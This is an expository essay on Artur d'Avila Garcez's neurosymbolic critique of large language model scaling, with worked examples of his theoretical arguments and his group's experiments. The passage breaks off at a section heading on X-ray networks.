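# Artur d'Avila Garcez on large language models, scaling and trustworthy AI

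## Garcez's position and the ideas behind it

Artur d'Avila Garcez is a computer scientist and professor at City St George's, University of London. He works on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, with symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules or formulas and draws conclusions by manipulating them. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, he has steadily criticized how companies build large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals. He thinks that making these networks larger will not make them trustworthy, because they lack logic.

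Garcez held the constructive half of that view long before LLMs existed. In the 1990s he was a PhD student of the logician Dov Gabbay. In *AI beyond ChatGPT*, an article for Gabbay's 80th birthday, Garcez (2025) thanks him for leaving a student free to pursue ideas that were then unorthodox. Garcez received his doctorate from Imperial College London in 2000, according to his staff page at City St George's, University of London. He then wrote *Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems* (2002) with Gabbay and Broda, and *Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Reasoning* (2009) with Gabbay and Luís Lamb. The second book shows how neural networks can compute with several kinds of logic, including logics of time and of what agents know. Garcez was also founding co-chair of NeSy, the conference on neurosymbolic AI, which has met every year since a first workshop in Edinburgh in 2005, and he is an editor-in-chief of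 the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*.

### Next tokens and explicit rules

An LLM produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token that might come next. The program around it picks a token, appends it, and runs the same network on the longer text. Garcez writes this step as $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the tokens available at time $t$ and $f$ is the function the network learned in training. The same loop produces summaries, translations, computer code and chain of thought, which is the intermediate text a model generates to break a problem into steps before it answers. Garcez attributes much of the trouble with LLMs to this loop, because each step takes earlier output as its input, so a small error can carry through everything after it.

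A symbolic system works from rules, such as "whenever X exceeds Y and Y exceeds Z, X exceeds Z." Given the facts that a exceeds b and b exceeds c, the program substitutes the names into the rule and derives that a exceeds c. It needs no example in which a and c appear together, and anyone can read the rule and dispute it. But the rules are hard to obtain. The expert systems of the 1980s relied on people to write them by hand.

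Garcez fits both into a history of AI in three waves. The first was expert systems, which were well-founded but inefficient compared with later methods. The second, from the 2010s, was deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. It learns efficiently from data, but its reasoning is unsound, meaning it can go from true premises to a false conclusion. He expects the third wave to be neurosymbolic. He also thinks the two sides did not have to separate. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons with a logical calculus in 1943, and Alan Turing sketched a kind of neural network in 1948. On Garcez's account, the field split into symbolic and neural camps after the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and this slowed progress because each camp had its own conferences and journals.

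### Integrated and hybrid systems

There are two broad ways to combine neural networks with logic. One is an integrated system, in which the designer builds the logic into the network's structure or training. A translation algorithm can turn rules such as "A if B and C and not D" into neurons, connections and starting weights, ideally with a proof that the resulting network computes exactly what the rules imply. Alternatively, the designer can add a penalty to the loss function, the score that training is meant to reduce, whenever the network's outputs break a rule.

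In a hybrid system, the network works with a separate symbolic program. An LLM might look up facts in a knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them) or pass its output to a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a formal proof).

The line between integrated and hybrid systems is not sharp. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, Garcez and Lamb (2020) list Logic Tensor Networks, a loss-function method that Garcez developed with other co-authors, as a form of integration, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the result as a hybrid. They write that researchers can learn more from integration about what neural networks can and cannot represent, but that hybrids may be the better choice in practice because some symbolic operations are notoriously hard to carry out inside a network.

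Garcez (2025) argues that an LLM on its own is not neurosymbolic, because having symbols as input and output is not enough. The paper, *Neurosymbolic AI*, is dated 19 December, and its subtitle refers to the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a footnote, he adds that the combination of an LLM that writes code and a computer that executes it is neurosymbolic. Many current products would therefore count as neurosymbolic for some tasks but not for others.

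### The neurosymbolic cycle

Garcez's main proposal is a procedure for building AI systems, which he calls the neurosymbolic cycle. He and Lamb compared it to using a compiler and a decompiler. A compiler turns readable code into something a machine can run efficiently, and the cycle similarly turns rules into a network. Like a decompiler, it also recovers a readable description from a trained network. The cycle starts with a partly trained network and runs as follows.

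1. **Extract.** An algorithm produces a symbolic description of what the network, or a small part of it, has learned so far. It can query the network as an oracle and fit a decision tree to the answers, or probe the network's internal activity for concepts and the rules that connect them. The developer then measures fidelity, the degree to which the description agrees with the network. If a set of rules gave the network's answer on 95 of 100 test inputs, its fidelity on that test would be 95 per cent.
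2. **Reason.** People and programs work on the description with formal logic. Suppose the extracted rule is "A implies B". A domain expert can ask what would follow if B were false, whether B is true only when A is, or what smallest change to A would bring the probability of B below one half. The expert can also correct a rule that is wrong.
3. **Compress.** The developer puts the checked knowledge back into a smaller network, which then trains on more data. New data can contradict a rule, and in that case learning revises it.

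A description extracted from a network can have high fidelity and still be false, because the network may be wrong about the world. Garcez says extraction only tries to make sense of the network. He hopes that repeated passes will bring the network and the rules closer to reality, but says there are no guarantees.

His own illustration uses two toy tasks. A network learns which of two towers of blocks is taller from pictures of them, and which of two handwritten digits is larger. The digit task is more abstract, since nothing in the picture of a 7 shows that it is greater than a 3. The rule about X, Y and Z above applies to both tasks. A system that extracted it from the towers could reuse it on the digits, and should then need fewer digit examples. Garcez also expects the rule to hold for towers and numbers of any size.

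Scaling usually means improving models by adding parameters (the adjustable weights), data and computing power. Garcez wants to scale the number of times the cycle runs, and his recipe is "learn a little, reason a little, repeat". If it works, each pass leaves a more compact network and a larger stock of checked rules. The next task starts from those rules instead of from nothing, so the data requirement should fall over time.

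Garcez calls the extraction step the main bottleneck. For a network the size of an LLM, he describes it as "a daunting task, if not impossible", so he insists on working with small parts and partly trained networks rather than waiting until the whole system is finished. He also thinks networks that handle both images and text are more promising targets than text-only networks, because one kind of data can help determine the meaning of the other.

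### What he has claimed, and when

Garcez's view of scaling hardened over about five years. In December 2020, he and Lamb were writing mainly about deep learning in general, not LLMs. They took up three existing criticisms of deep learning, that it is brittle, lacks explainability, and uses far too much data and energy. They agreed with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus on the value of hybrid systems, and argued against single undivided networks with millions of parameters. The journal version of the paper, *Neurosymbolic AI* (Garcez and Lamb, 2023), appeared after ChatGPT's release.

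Garcez (2024) took a sharper tone in *AI Risk and Neurosymbolic AI*, the slides for a talk to Italian logicians on 26 June 2024. He wrote that LLMs were reaching a plateau and that chain-of-thought prompting "is a hack", because it adjusts the input of a misbehaving model after training instead of controlling the training itself. He asked whether some future GPT could become AGI, and answered no.

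By May 2025 OpenAI had released o1, a model that uses extra computation to produce a chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, Tran, Mota and Garcez (2025) accepted that o1 had improved on reasoning and coding benchmarks, but called it stubbornly poor at multiplication, planning and formal reasoning. They wrote that larger scale had not produced AGI, and that the claim that scale is all you need "has not been confirmed".

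A few weeks later, Garcez made the case to a general audience in *The Conversation*, which publishes articles by academics. He called the errors of LLMs "intractable" and said that gradual improvement could not cure them. He also made his largest promise for the alternative, neurosymbolic AI, saying that it should never hallucinate, or confidently state something it has made up. He was more modest in July, when he spoke to specialists at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. In the abstract of his talk, printed in the seminar report *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI* (Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), he called eliminating hallucinations "the intended goal".

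Garcez thought the rollout of GPT-5 that August was underwhelming. In an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing, he wrote that improvements were plateauing while costs escalated, and that AI had reached the limits of one particular approach. The December 2025 paper repeats the May verdict on scale almost word for word, but the ending now states that the approach "has failed". In both papers the verdict directly follows the observation that scaling did not produce AGI, so he is judging the approach a failure at reaching AGI. By AGI he means the ability to adapt to novelty from only a few examples, which is a demanding standard.

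*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, August 2026) is Garcez's most recent statement, written with 16 others, including Lamb. It proposes a scheme for classifying AI systems and counts many successful ones as neurosymbolic. The group still treats hallucination as a persistent problem, four years after ChatGPT by their count, and holds that fully reliable inference will need formal as well as implicit reasoning. But they also acknowledge "rapid advances in LLM reasoning" and do not say that scaling has failed. Because the paper has 17 authors, it is hard to know how far its milder wording reflects a change in Garcez's own view.

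### What he grants

Garcez writes in *AI beyond ChatGPT* that deep learning has shown that neural networks "must be the substrate of AI", the layer on which everything else runs. He does not want to go back to expert systems. He repeatedly calls LLMs a great engineering achievement and praises their summaries, translations and code, at least when users know enough to catch the mistakes. In the 2024 slides he put a "yes" beside mathematical, visual, commonsense and causal reasoning, and a "no" beside analogy, planning and expert knowledge.

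Common sense has proved easier to learn from data than to formalise. Researchers spent decades trying to write it down in formal logic, but Tran and colleagues concede that LLMs have achieved much better results on the benchmarks.

He also sees the industry moving partly in his direction. One example is distillation, in which developers train a smaller network to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done. Garcez regards this as knowledge extraction followed by compression, but without the readable description in between, and he thinks this omission limits how much distillation can improve reliability and reuse. Another example is test-time computing, the extra computation that a model performs while answering. He argues that computers reason by searching through possibilities, so a model that searches before it answers is a step towards the reasoning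 part of his cycle. He admits that his picture of how such models work is partly guesswork, and asks readers to assume a "GPT-Go", a language model with a tree search added in the style of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program.

Garcez wrote in *The Conversation* that his approach is easiest to apply in niche areas with clear rules, and that general models will need more research on extraction.

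### Four complaints

Garcez makes at least four objections to LLMs and tends not to distinguish between them. An LLM could improve on one without improving on the others.

**Reliability** is the problem Garcez raises most often. LLMs invent sources and facts, and a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer. His standard example is a US law professor whom ChatGPT falsely accused of sexual harassment. Companies correct such failures with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours answers like the ones they prefer. Garcez objects that this is expensive and fixes failures case by case, while one bad hallucination is enough to destroy trust. Error rates and tests that ask the same question in different words can provide evidence for or against this complaint.

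**Extrapolation** means giving correct answers on cases outside the range of the training data. A model could be dependable on familiar problems and still fail to extrapolate. As a simple example, Garcez and Lamb say that a network that has learned $f(x) = x$ from a limited set of numbers should get it right for every number, which a symbolic description of the function does trivially. Tests of extrapolation use problems that are longer or larger than those in training, or different in kind. Theorems about what networks can represent are also relevant.

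**Explainability** is another separate issue. Garcez calls AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, arguably the greatest achievement of AI to date, but he finds it unsatisfactory that such accurate predictions come without a description that would help scientists understand them. More accuracy would not solve this problem. Explainability requires a high-fidelity description that someone can extract and that a doctor or an auditor can use. Much of what he says about safety and accountability depends on explainability, since he wants people to be able to inspect a system and intervene in it.

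**Data and energy use** is the last of the four and the most directly measurable. Garcez says that scaling needs "unimaginable amounts of data", uses a great deal of power and raises questions of copyright, whereas a system that reuses knowledge should need less data and power. To compare the two approaches, one would hold performance fixed and count the training examples, parameters and electricity each uses, including those used to extract and check the rules.

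## Theoretical arguments about reasoning and extrapolation

Garcez bases his criticisms of LLMs' reliability and extrapolation on theory as well as observed failures. He argues that an LLM that is fed its own output must accumulate errors. In his view, explicit rules hold for unseen cases, and a mathematician can prove that a suitably built network obeys them.

### Errors that accumulate

The argument starts from the next-token loop, in which each step builds on earlier output. Garcez writes of an "inevitable accumulation of errors" in the network's calculations, and credits the computer scientist Leslie Valiant with identifying the problem. He gives no error rate, but a simple calculation (not his) illustrates the problem. If a model gets each step of a 100-step argument right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent and uncorrected, the chance of a flawless argument is $0.99^{100}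 \approx 0.37$.

Both assumptions matter a good deal. If the average error rate stays at 1 per cent but all the errors fall on the harder half of the questions, at 2 per cent a step, the easy half always comes out right and the hard half about 13 per cent of the time, which makes 57 per cent overall. Correction helps more. If the model works out every step three times and keeps the majority answer, and the three attempts fail independently, the error per step drops to about 3 in 10,000 and the chance of a flawless argument rises to 97 per cent. That is optimistic, since attempts by the same model tend to share their mistakes. John von Neumann studied this kind of redundancy in his 1952 lectures on building reliable organisms from unreliable components. Garcez cites those lectures, but as evidence that logic and neural networks were once a single subject.

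It is also unclear which errors are supposed to accumulate. Garcez writes about approximation errors in continuous numbers and proposes moving to discrete rules to fix them. But an LLM already makes a discrete choice at every step, when it picks a token. A small numerical error that does not change which token is picked does not affect the text, so it need not compound the way wrong tokens can. The argument is therefore a reason to expect problems on long, unchecked tasks, but it does not show how serious they will be or that they are inevitable.

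Garcez extends the argument to reasoning models with his "GPT-Go" picture, in which the model spends its "thinking" time building a tree of sub-prompts. He calls this trial and error and expects such a model to solve one task today and fail at a very similar one tomorrow, as in tests where changing only the names lowered scores. He also cites work on models trained on generated text, though that work concerns training rather than how models answer prompts.

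Trial and error can still be sound, depending on how the system decides which attempts to keep. AlphaGo also tried out moves, and the rules of Go determine the winner. If an LLM evaluates its own attempts, its evaluation may fail in the same places as its reasoning, whereas a proof checker rejects a wrong proof regardless of how the model produced it.

### Rules that reach beyond the data

Garcez's case on extrapolation leans heavily on the greater-than rule from his towers and digits. In first-order logic, which has variables and can express "for all", the rule is

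$$\forall X,Y,Z\;\big(G(X,Y) \wedge G(Y,Z) \rightarrow G(X,Z)\big).$$

$G(X,Y)$ means that $X$ is greater than $Y$. The variables can stand for any objects of the same type, so the transitivity rule covers towers far taller than any in the training pictures. Ten towers form 45 pairs, but a network only needs to compare the nine neighbouring pairs in order of height, because the other 36 follow from the rule. Garcez makes the same point about extrapolation with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, which one recursive procedure solves for a stack of any height.

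Propositional logic has no variables, only whole statements such as "tower 1 is taller than tower 2", so it would need a separate version of the rule for every choice of three objects. Ten objects would require 1,000 versions (counting repeats), and a hundred would require a million. In 1988 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained that neural networks had a "propositional fixation" of this kind. Garcez suspects that McCarthy may have been right, and that this restriction may explain why networks compute so efficiently. I would not treat the restriction as an absolute limit.

 

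d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, list a proved match between one class of graph neural networks and a fragment of first-order logic, although that fragment has only two variables and the greater-than rule uses three.

The harder problem is how to generalize from finite data to a claim about all cases. d'Avila Garcez and Odense concede that a training set does not logically determine the label of an unseen example. Learning relies on the assumption that, in the world, similar inputs tend to have similar labels. The same problem applies to extracted rules.

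Dice make a good counterexample (again, not one of Garcez's). Say that one die beats another if it rolls higher more often than not. Among dice numbered 1 to 6, 2 to 7, 3 to 8 and so on, this relation is transitive in every trio, and a learner would extract the greater-than rule perfectly. Now take three dice numbered (2, 4, 9), (1, 6, 8) and (3, 5, 7), with each number on two faces. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. So the rule is false for dice in general, and a learner could not have discovered this from the original sample. We can trust the rule for heights and whole numbers because measurement and arithmetic give us other grounds for it.

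Garcez says that extrapolation requires a measure of fidelity. But fidelity measures how closely a rule extracted from a network matches that network on tested inputs. If the network goes wrong outside that range while the rule stays right, fidelity is low where the rule is most useful. Evidence that a rule extrapolates has to come from new tests, a proof or an expert.

Prior knowledge can still improve the odds, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense work out when. Training could end at any of many complete labellings that fit the training data, and only one of them is true. Suppose the developer adds a rule that the true labelling obeys. If this removes the labellings that break the rule and leaves the relative chances of the others alone, then

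$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{true}) = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{rule obeyed})}.$$

With made-up numbers, if training found the true labelling 10 per cent of the time and a labelling that obeys the rule 40 per cent of the time, adding the rule would raise the chance of finding the true labelling to 25 per cent. The two authors warn that the condition may not hold, because the extra term can change the loss function unpredictably and make the true labelling harder to find.

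They also mention reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies a rule in a way nobody intended. The transitivity rule for "greater than" allows this, because a network could also satisfy it by learning "less than" or by answering "no" to every comparison.

### Correlation and what-if questions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal reasoning into three levels: association (what is), intervention (what if) and counterfactuals (why). He argues that neural networks reach only the first. Garcez sees this as in line with McCarthy's complaint, although McCarthy was concerned with variables rather than causes. Garcez accepts Pearl's view for the sake of argument, but replies that a user can go beyond association by extracting rules from the network. If an extracted rule is A → B, where A and B represent activity in two sets of neurons, an expert can ask what-if questions about it,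 such as what would follow if B were false.

The reply works for questions about the network, with one qualification that Garcez does not discuss. In logic, A → B and "not B" together imply "not A". An intervention in Pearl's sense instead forces B to be false and leaves B's causes unchanged. If the neurons in A feed the neurons in B, switching off B does not affect A. The rule alone therefore cannot answer the what-if question. The developer also has to know which neurons feed which, but this information is available for an artificial network, and the developer can make the change and run the network to see what happens.

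A rule extracted from a network may accurately describe how the network behaves but may not show what would happen in the world. Suppose a network trained on hospital records has learned that patients on a certain drug tend to be very ill. An extracted rule would correctly predict that the network's risk score falls when someone deletes the drug from a patient's record, even though taking the patient off the drug might kill them.

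### Proving that a network computes logic

Garcez's positive case is strongest where he has theorems. Tran and colleagues give one for the Logical Boltzmann Machine, a method for turning any formula of propositional logic into a restricted Boltzmann machine. This is a network with a layer of visible units and a layer of hidden units, with connections only between the layers. Each unit is either 0 or 1. Every state of the network has a numerical energy, and the network tends to move towards low-energy states. The method sets the weights so that the lowest-energy states are exactly the ones that make the formula true.

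Take A → B, which is false only when A is true and B is false. One usually rewrites it as "not A, or B", but both parts of that are true when A is false and B is true, and the method needs parts that are never true together. So write it as (A ∧ B) ∨ ¬A. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 for true and 0 for false. Each part becomes a product that equals 1 when the part is true, and the energy is minus their sum:

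$$E = -\big(ab + (1-a)\big).$$

This energy is −1 on the three assignments that satisfy the formula and 0 on the other.

The product $ab$ would need a direct connection between two visible units, which a restricted Boltzmann machine does not have. The paper's next step therefore gives each part its own hidden unit, $h_1$ for A ∧ B and $h_2$ for ¬A, and picks a number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1:

$$E = -h_1(a + b - 2 + \epsilon) - h_2(-a + \epsilon).$$

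Each bracket equals $\epsilon$ when its part of the formula is true and is negative otherwise, so switching on a hidden unit lowers the energy only when that part is true. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the two versions compare as follows.

| $a$ | $b$ | A → B | Energy with products | Lowest energy with hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | true | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | true | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | false | 0 | 0 |
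| 1 | 1 | true | −1 | −0.5 |

The minimum is now $-\epsilon$ instead of −1, so dividing the lowest energy by $-\epsilon$ recovers the truth value. The same construction works for any propositional formula, because one can rewrite any formula as its truth table, and no two rows of the table are true together.

To reason with the machine, one fixes the values of some visible units, and the network searches for values of the rest. With $a$ fixed at 1, only $b = 1$ reaches the minimum energy, and with $b$ fixed at 0, only $a = 0$ does. The search starts from random values and keeps the states whose energy is low enough. This is also trial and error, but the theorem justifies the test of success.

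The theorem does not make the search fast, and in the group's tests the search handled only about 100 variables. Rewriting a formula can also take a lot of computation, since a truth table for $n$ variables has $2^n$ rows, though Tran and colleagues give a method that takes less for formulas that are already lists of "or" clauses. The proof covers the weights as constructed, but further training changes them. d'Avila Garcez and Odense acknowledge that knowledge built into the weights may disappear during training, with no mathematical guarantee against it. Putting the rules in the loss function penalizes violations throughout training, but the trained network may then satisfy the rules only approximately.

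### What counts as encoding a rule

The Boltzmann machine is one of many constructions, and *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022; journal version 2025) gives a general definition. The definition uses a map from each state of the network to the situations it represents, the set of states into which the network eventually settles, and a way of combining what those states represent. Call the combined set of situations $\mathcal{M}_N$, and call the set of situations in which the rules hold $\mathcal{M}_L$. The network is a "neural model" of the rules if $\mathcal{M}_N$ is not empty and lies inside $\mathcal{M}_L$. It is a "semantic encoding" if, in addition, the statements true in every situation in $\mathcal{M}_N$ are exactly those that the rules imply.

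The rule A → B shows the difference between a semantic encoding and a neural model. A network that settles into each of the three states that satisfy the rule is a semantic encoding of it. A network that always settles into the state where A and B are both true never breaks the rule, so it is a neural model. It is not a semantic encoding, because A is always true in that network and the rule does not imply A.

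If any map is allowed, any network encodes any set of rules. d'Avila Garcez and Odense compare this to the philosopher John Searle's remark that the wall behind him implements the WordStar word processor, if the wall's states can be matched to the program's states at will. They want to allow only maps that are relevant to what the network is learning, but say that nobody has yet produced general conditions for this. Extraction has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which pattern of activity counts as "taller than".

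*From Neural Networks to Logical Theories* (El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, including Garcez, 2025) brings the theory closer to the networks behind LLMs. It builds on the "fibring" of neural networks, an idea that Garcez and Gabbay published in 2004, in which the activity of one network sets the weights of a second, whose output then goes back into the first. Logicians had already used fibring to combine modal logics, which use possible worlds to deal with notions such as necessity and time. The paper proves that, for inputs made of 0s and 1s, a fibred network outputs "true" exactly when a corresponding formula holds at the corresponding world. It then shows that fibred networks can reproduce graph neural networks and transformer encoders, which are close relatives of the networks in LLMs.

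The important limit for extrapolation is that these results are "non-uniform", meaning that the formula can change with the input graph. For a transformer, it can therefore change with the length of the text. Showing that a network follows one rule at every length requires a single formula for all lengths, and El Harzli and colleagues leave that problem open for transformers. Their proof also assumes hard attention, in which only the highest-scoring tokens count, whereas LLMs normally spread attention over many tokens. The proof builds the basic formula by listing every combination of inputs on which the first network gives a positive output. With 100 inputs there are about $10^{30}$ combinations to check, so the resulting formula could be exact without explaining anything to a human reader.

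### Soundness and truth

Garcez describes neurosymbolic reasoning as "provably sound rather than benchmark dependent". Sound reasoning guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are true, and rules extracted from a network may be false.

Garcez's own example is the question "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" The system must first identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then his mother. If each lookup independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time, both succeed 81 per cent of the time. Garcez contrasts this with a chain of rules (A → B, B → C, C → D), which applies consistently over any number of steps. He concludes that even an approximate symbolic description "eliminates the accumulation of errors".

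That goes too far. Deduction adds no error of its own, but errors in the rules can add up, as our own calculation shows. Suppose each of the three rules fails in at most 5 per cent of all cases. Whenever A is true and D is false, at least one rule must have failed, so the derived rule A → D can fail in up to 15 per cent of all cases. If A is true in only 20 per cent of cases, the derived rule could fail in three quarters of the cases where it applies. With 20 such rules in a row, the upper bound reaches 100 per cent and no longer limits the error.

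Logic makes errors easier to correct, because a person can read a faulty rule and fix it once for every later deduction. A rule that is exactly right also stays right however many steps the reasoning takes. This is very useful in arithmetic or tax law, but less so in medicine, where many rules have exceptions.

Garcez replies that fidelity should be measured and the rules revised on each pass of the neurosymbolic cycle. He acknowledges that extracted rules describe the network only "up to fidelity error", which comes on top of the network's own error. If the rules agree with the network in 95 per cent of cases and the network is right in 95 per cent, the rules are guaranteed to be right in only 90 per cent.

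The reply also depends on extracting rules from trained networks, which Garcez admits may be impossible for LLMs. The Boltzmann machine theorem shows how to build a network from known rules, but an LLM developer has a trained network and needs to find its rules. D'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that proving a network and a set of rules match does not necessarily show how to translate one into the other. Garcez would therefore work on small parts of a network. Tran and colleagues hope that developers can combine verified modules into systems with overall guarantees, but describe this as an important research challenge.

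Some hybrid systems avoid the bottleneck. A proof assistant can check an LLM's proof line by line without anyone knowing how the network found it. The guarantee covers only that proof, not the network, and a person still has to make sure that the formal statement captures the original question. But the check requires no extracted rules, so the case for soundness is much stronger for this kind of hybrid than for the cycle applied to an LLM.

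## Experiments and case studies from Garcez's group

Garcez and his co-authors have tried their methods on molecules, chess endgames, photographs of animals, chest X-rays and the records of online gamblers. The models are small by current standards, and most of the tasks have only a few possible answers. Several headline figures look different when compared with a suitable baseline.

### The Logical Boltzmann Machine

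In *Logical Boltzmann Machines* (2021), Tran and d'Avila Garcez tested a network whose lowest-energy states are the solutions of a logical formula, measuring both how well it learns and how well it finds those solutions. Tran and colleagues reprinted the results in 2025 alongside new ones, so the best-known figures date from 2021.

To learn, the machine starts with background rules in its weights and then trains on examples. The seven data sets cover molecules that may cause mutations, a chess endgame, the people and courses in a university department, and four properties of possible Alzheimer's drugs. The two researchers compared the machine with Aleph, a symbolic program that learns rules; CILP++, an earlier neurosymbolic system; and an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine without rules. The table gives the scores in per cent.

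| Data set | Aleph | CILP++ | Ordinary network | Logical Boltzmann Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 80.9 | 91.7 | 95.6 | 96.3 |
| Chess endgame | 99.6 | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| University department | 84.9 | 70.0 | 89.1 | 89.4 |
| Alzheimer's: amine | 78.7 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 78.3 |
| Alzheimer's: acetyl | 69.5 | 65.5 | 62.9 | 66.8 |
| Alzheimer's: memory | 68.6 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 71.8 |
| Alzheimer's: toxicity | 80.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 | 85.0 |

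The Logical Boltzmann Machine comes first on five of the seven data sets. The comparison with the ordinary network is the most informative, because it comes closest to isolating what the rules added. The average gain over that network is 1.4 percentage points. On the first three data sets the gain is under one point and the confidence intervals overlap. The rules helped more on three of the Alzheimer's tasks, by two to four points. Tran and colleagues note that the two networks perform about equally when the ordinary network can already learn what the rules contain from the examples. The scores for Aleph and CILP++ come from an older paper, so comparisons with them are rougher.

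One formula in the solver test had 30 variables. To satisfy it, a specific 20 of them must be true, along with at least one of the other ten. There are about a billion ways to assign true and false to the variables, and 1,023 satisfy the formula. The machine found all 1,023 after about 7.5 million random samples, less than 0.75 per cent of the possibilities, and never accepted a wrong one.

That percentage makes the method look better than it is, because anyone who reads the formula can set the first twenty variables to true and has only 1,024 combinations left to check. Yet the machine needed about 7,000 samples for each solution. The running time also grew exponentially, from about 10 seconds with eight optional variables to 68 seconds with ten.

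Ordinary sampling worked on random formulas, of the kind researchers use to test solvers, with fewer than 40 variables, and a more elaborate search reached 100. Tran and colleagues say that the machine cannot yet compete with the best solvers. They report that leading symbolic programs for maximum satisfiability, a related problem in which the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible, can handle millions of variables. The group ran its machine against Loandra, a leading symbolic solver, on six of these problems, with 1,260 clauses each and a five-minute limit. Loandra won five of the six and satisfied 1,089 clauses on average, against 1,079 for the machine. The gap is more significant than it looks, because in the usual encoding of these problems, setting the variables by coin flip already satisfies about 945 clauses.

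Another experiment comes closer to what Garcez wants from such modules. Tran and colleagues placed a Logical Boltzmann Machine on top of image-recognition networks and gave it one rule: one object in a picture is part of another if and only if objects of the first type are normally parts of objects of the second, as screens are of televisions. The score was the probability of ranking a true part-whole pair above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The combined system scored 0.645, against 0.598 for Logic Tensor Networks and 0.644 for another neurosymbolic system. But only the Logical Boltzmann Machine had the rule, so the result is better evidence that the rule was useful than that the machine was the best way to apply it.

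### How a rule enters the loss function

Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, put the rules in the loss function instead. Each predicate, such as "is a zebra", becomes a network output between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Fuzzy logic then supplies arithmetic for "and", "or" and "if". One common choice gives "if A then B" the truth value $1 - a + ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the truth values of A and B. Take the rule "if it is a striped horse, it is a zebra". If the network gives a picture 0.9 for "striped horse" and 0.2 for "zebra", the rule is true to degree 0.28. Raising the zebra output to 0.8 lifts that to 0.82. For a rule about all pictures, the developer averages over the $n$ examples available, and the loss is the shortfall from complete truth:

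$$L = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - a_i + a_i b_i\big).$$

The method allows other averages and other versions of "if", but they share two weaknesses with this one. An average can hide exceptions, so a rule that is true to degree 0.98 over 3,000 pictures may fail completely on 60 of them. The formula also equals 1 whenever $a$ is 0, which allows a reasoning shortcut in which the network satisfies the rule by no longer recognising striped horses.

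Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-symbolic integration for fairness in AI*, applied the method to gender bias, using three real data sets for predicting income, credit risk and reoffending. They first trained a network without constraints and looked for unwanted behaviour with SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. They then sorted women and men into risk classes based on the network's assessment and added a rule for each class. In the credit example, women in a class should default if and only if men in the matching class do. With averaging, this means the two groups should have equal predicted default rates.

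They aimed for demographic parity, a fairness measure that compares how often each group gets a given prediction. If a bank's model approves 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the gap is 15 points. The survey *Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy* (2023) reports that their method beat two others "by a considerable margin", but gives no figures for the margin in its account of the study. One of the other methods penalises violations during training, and the other is built on a simple probabilistic classifier. The original researchers later described the result more cautiously as better fairness with accuracy maintained.

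The result is useful but unsurprising, since the constraint pushes the network directly towards what the test measures. The developer still has to decide which definition of fairness the logical rule should enforce, which is hard because definitions can contradict each other. The risk classes also came from the network itself, so a mistake in how it ranked people could remain after the correction.

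### Zebras and a quagga

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, used the same method to query and then change a trained image classifier. They present this approach as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they call ineffective, and also unethical because it relies on poorly paid workers who spend hours looking at hate speech and images of abuse. The experiment comes from *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding* (2021).

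The researchers studied GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. For each concept, such as stripes or membership of the horse family, they collected 150 pictures that showed it and 150 that did not. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input and outputs the degree to which the concept is present. They used the probes to test how far logical statements held for the network. "Every striped member of the horse family is a zebra" was true to degree 0.98 over 3,000 pictures.

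Next, the researchers showed the network a picture of a quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat, and the network classified it as a zebra. To show how a user who disagreed could change this answer, they added the rule that a striped, horse-like animal that is not black and white is not a zebra. Five rounds of retraining raised the degree to which the network satisfied this rule from 0.09 to 0.94 and lowered the zebra output for the quagga to 0.08. The probes still detected a striped member of the horse family in the picture (0.97), so the network had not come to satisfy the rule by ceasing to detect the stripes.

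Editing a network this precisely would be valuable, but the test covers one rule and one named exception, and the paper gives no figures for how retraining affected the other classes. The experiment shows that a network can be controlled, but not that the control makes it more accurate. Zoologists now class the quagga as a subspecies of the plains zebra, so the network's first answer was defensible and the correction made it worse.

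In a footnote, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez note that "for all" covers only the available pictures inside the network, but can cover infinitely many cases in logic. They conjecture that only symbolic reasoning can extrapolate beyond what a network reaches by generalization. This is the strongest form of Garcez's claim about extrapolation, and in 2024 it was still a conjecture. They write that a proof "should confirm the need for neurosymbolic AI".

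### A doctor edits an X-ray network

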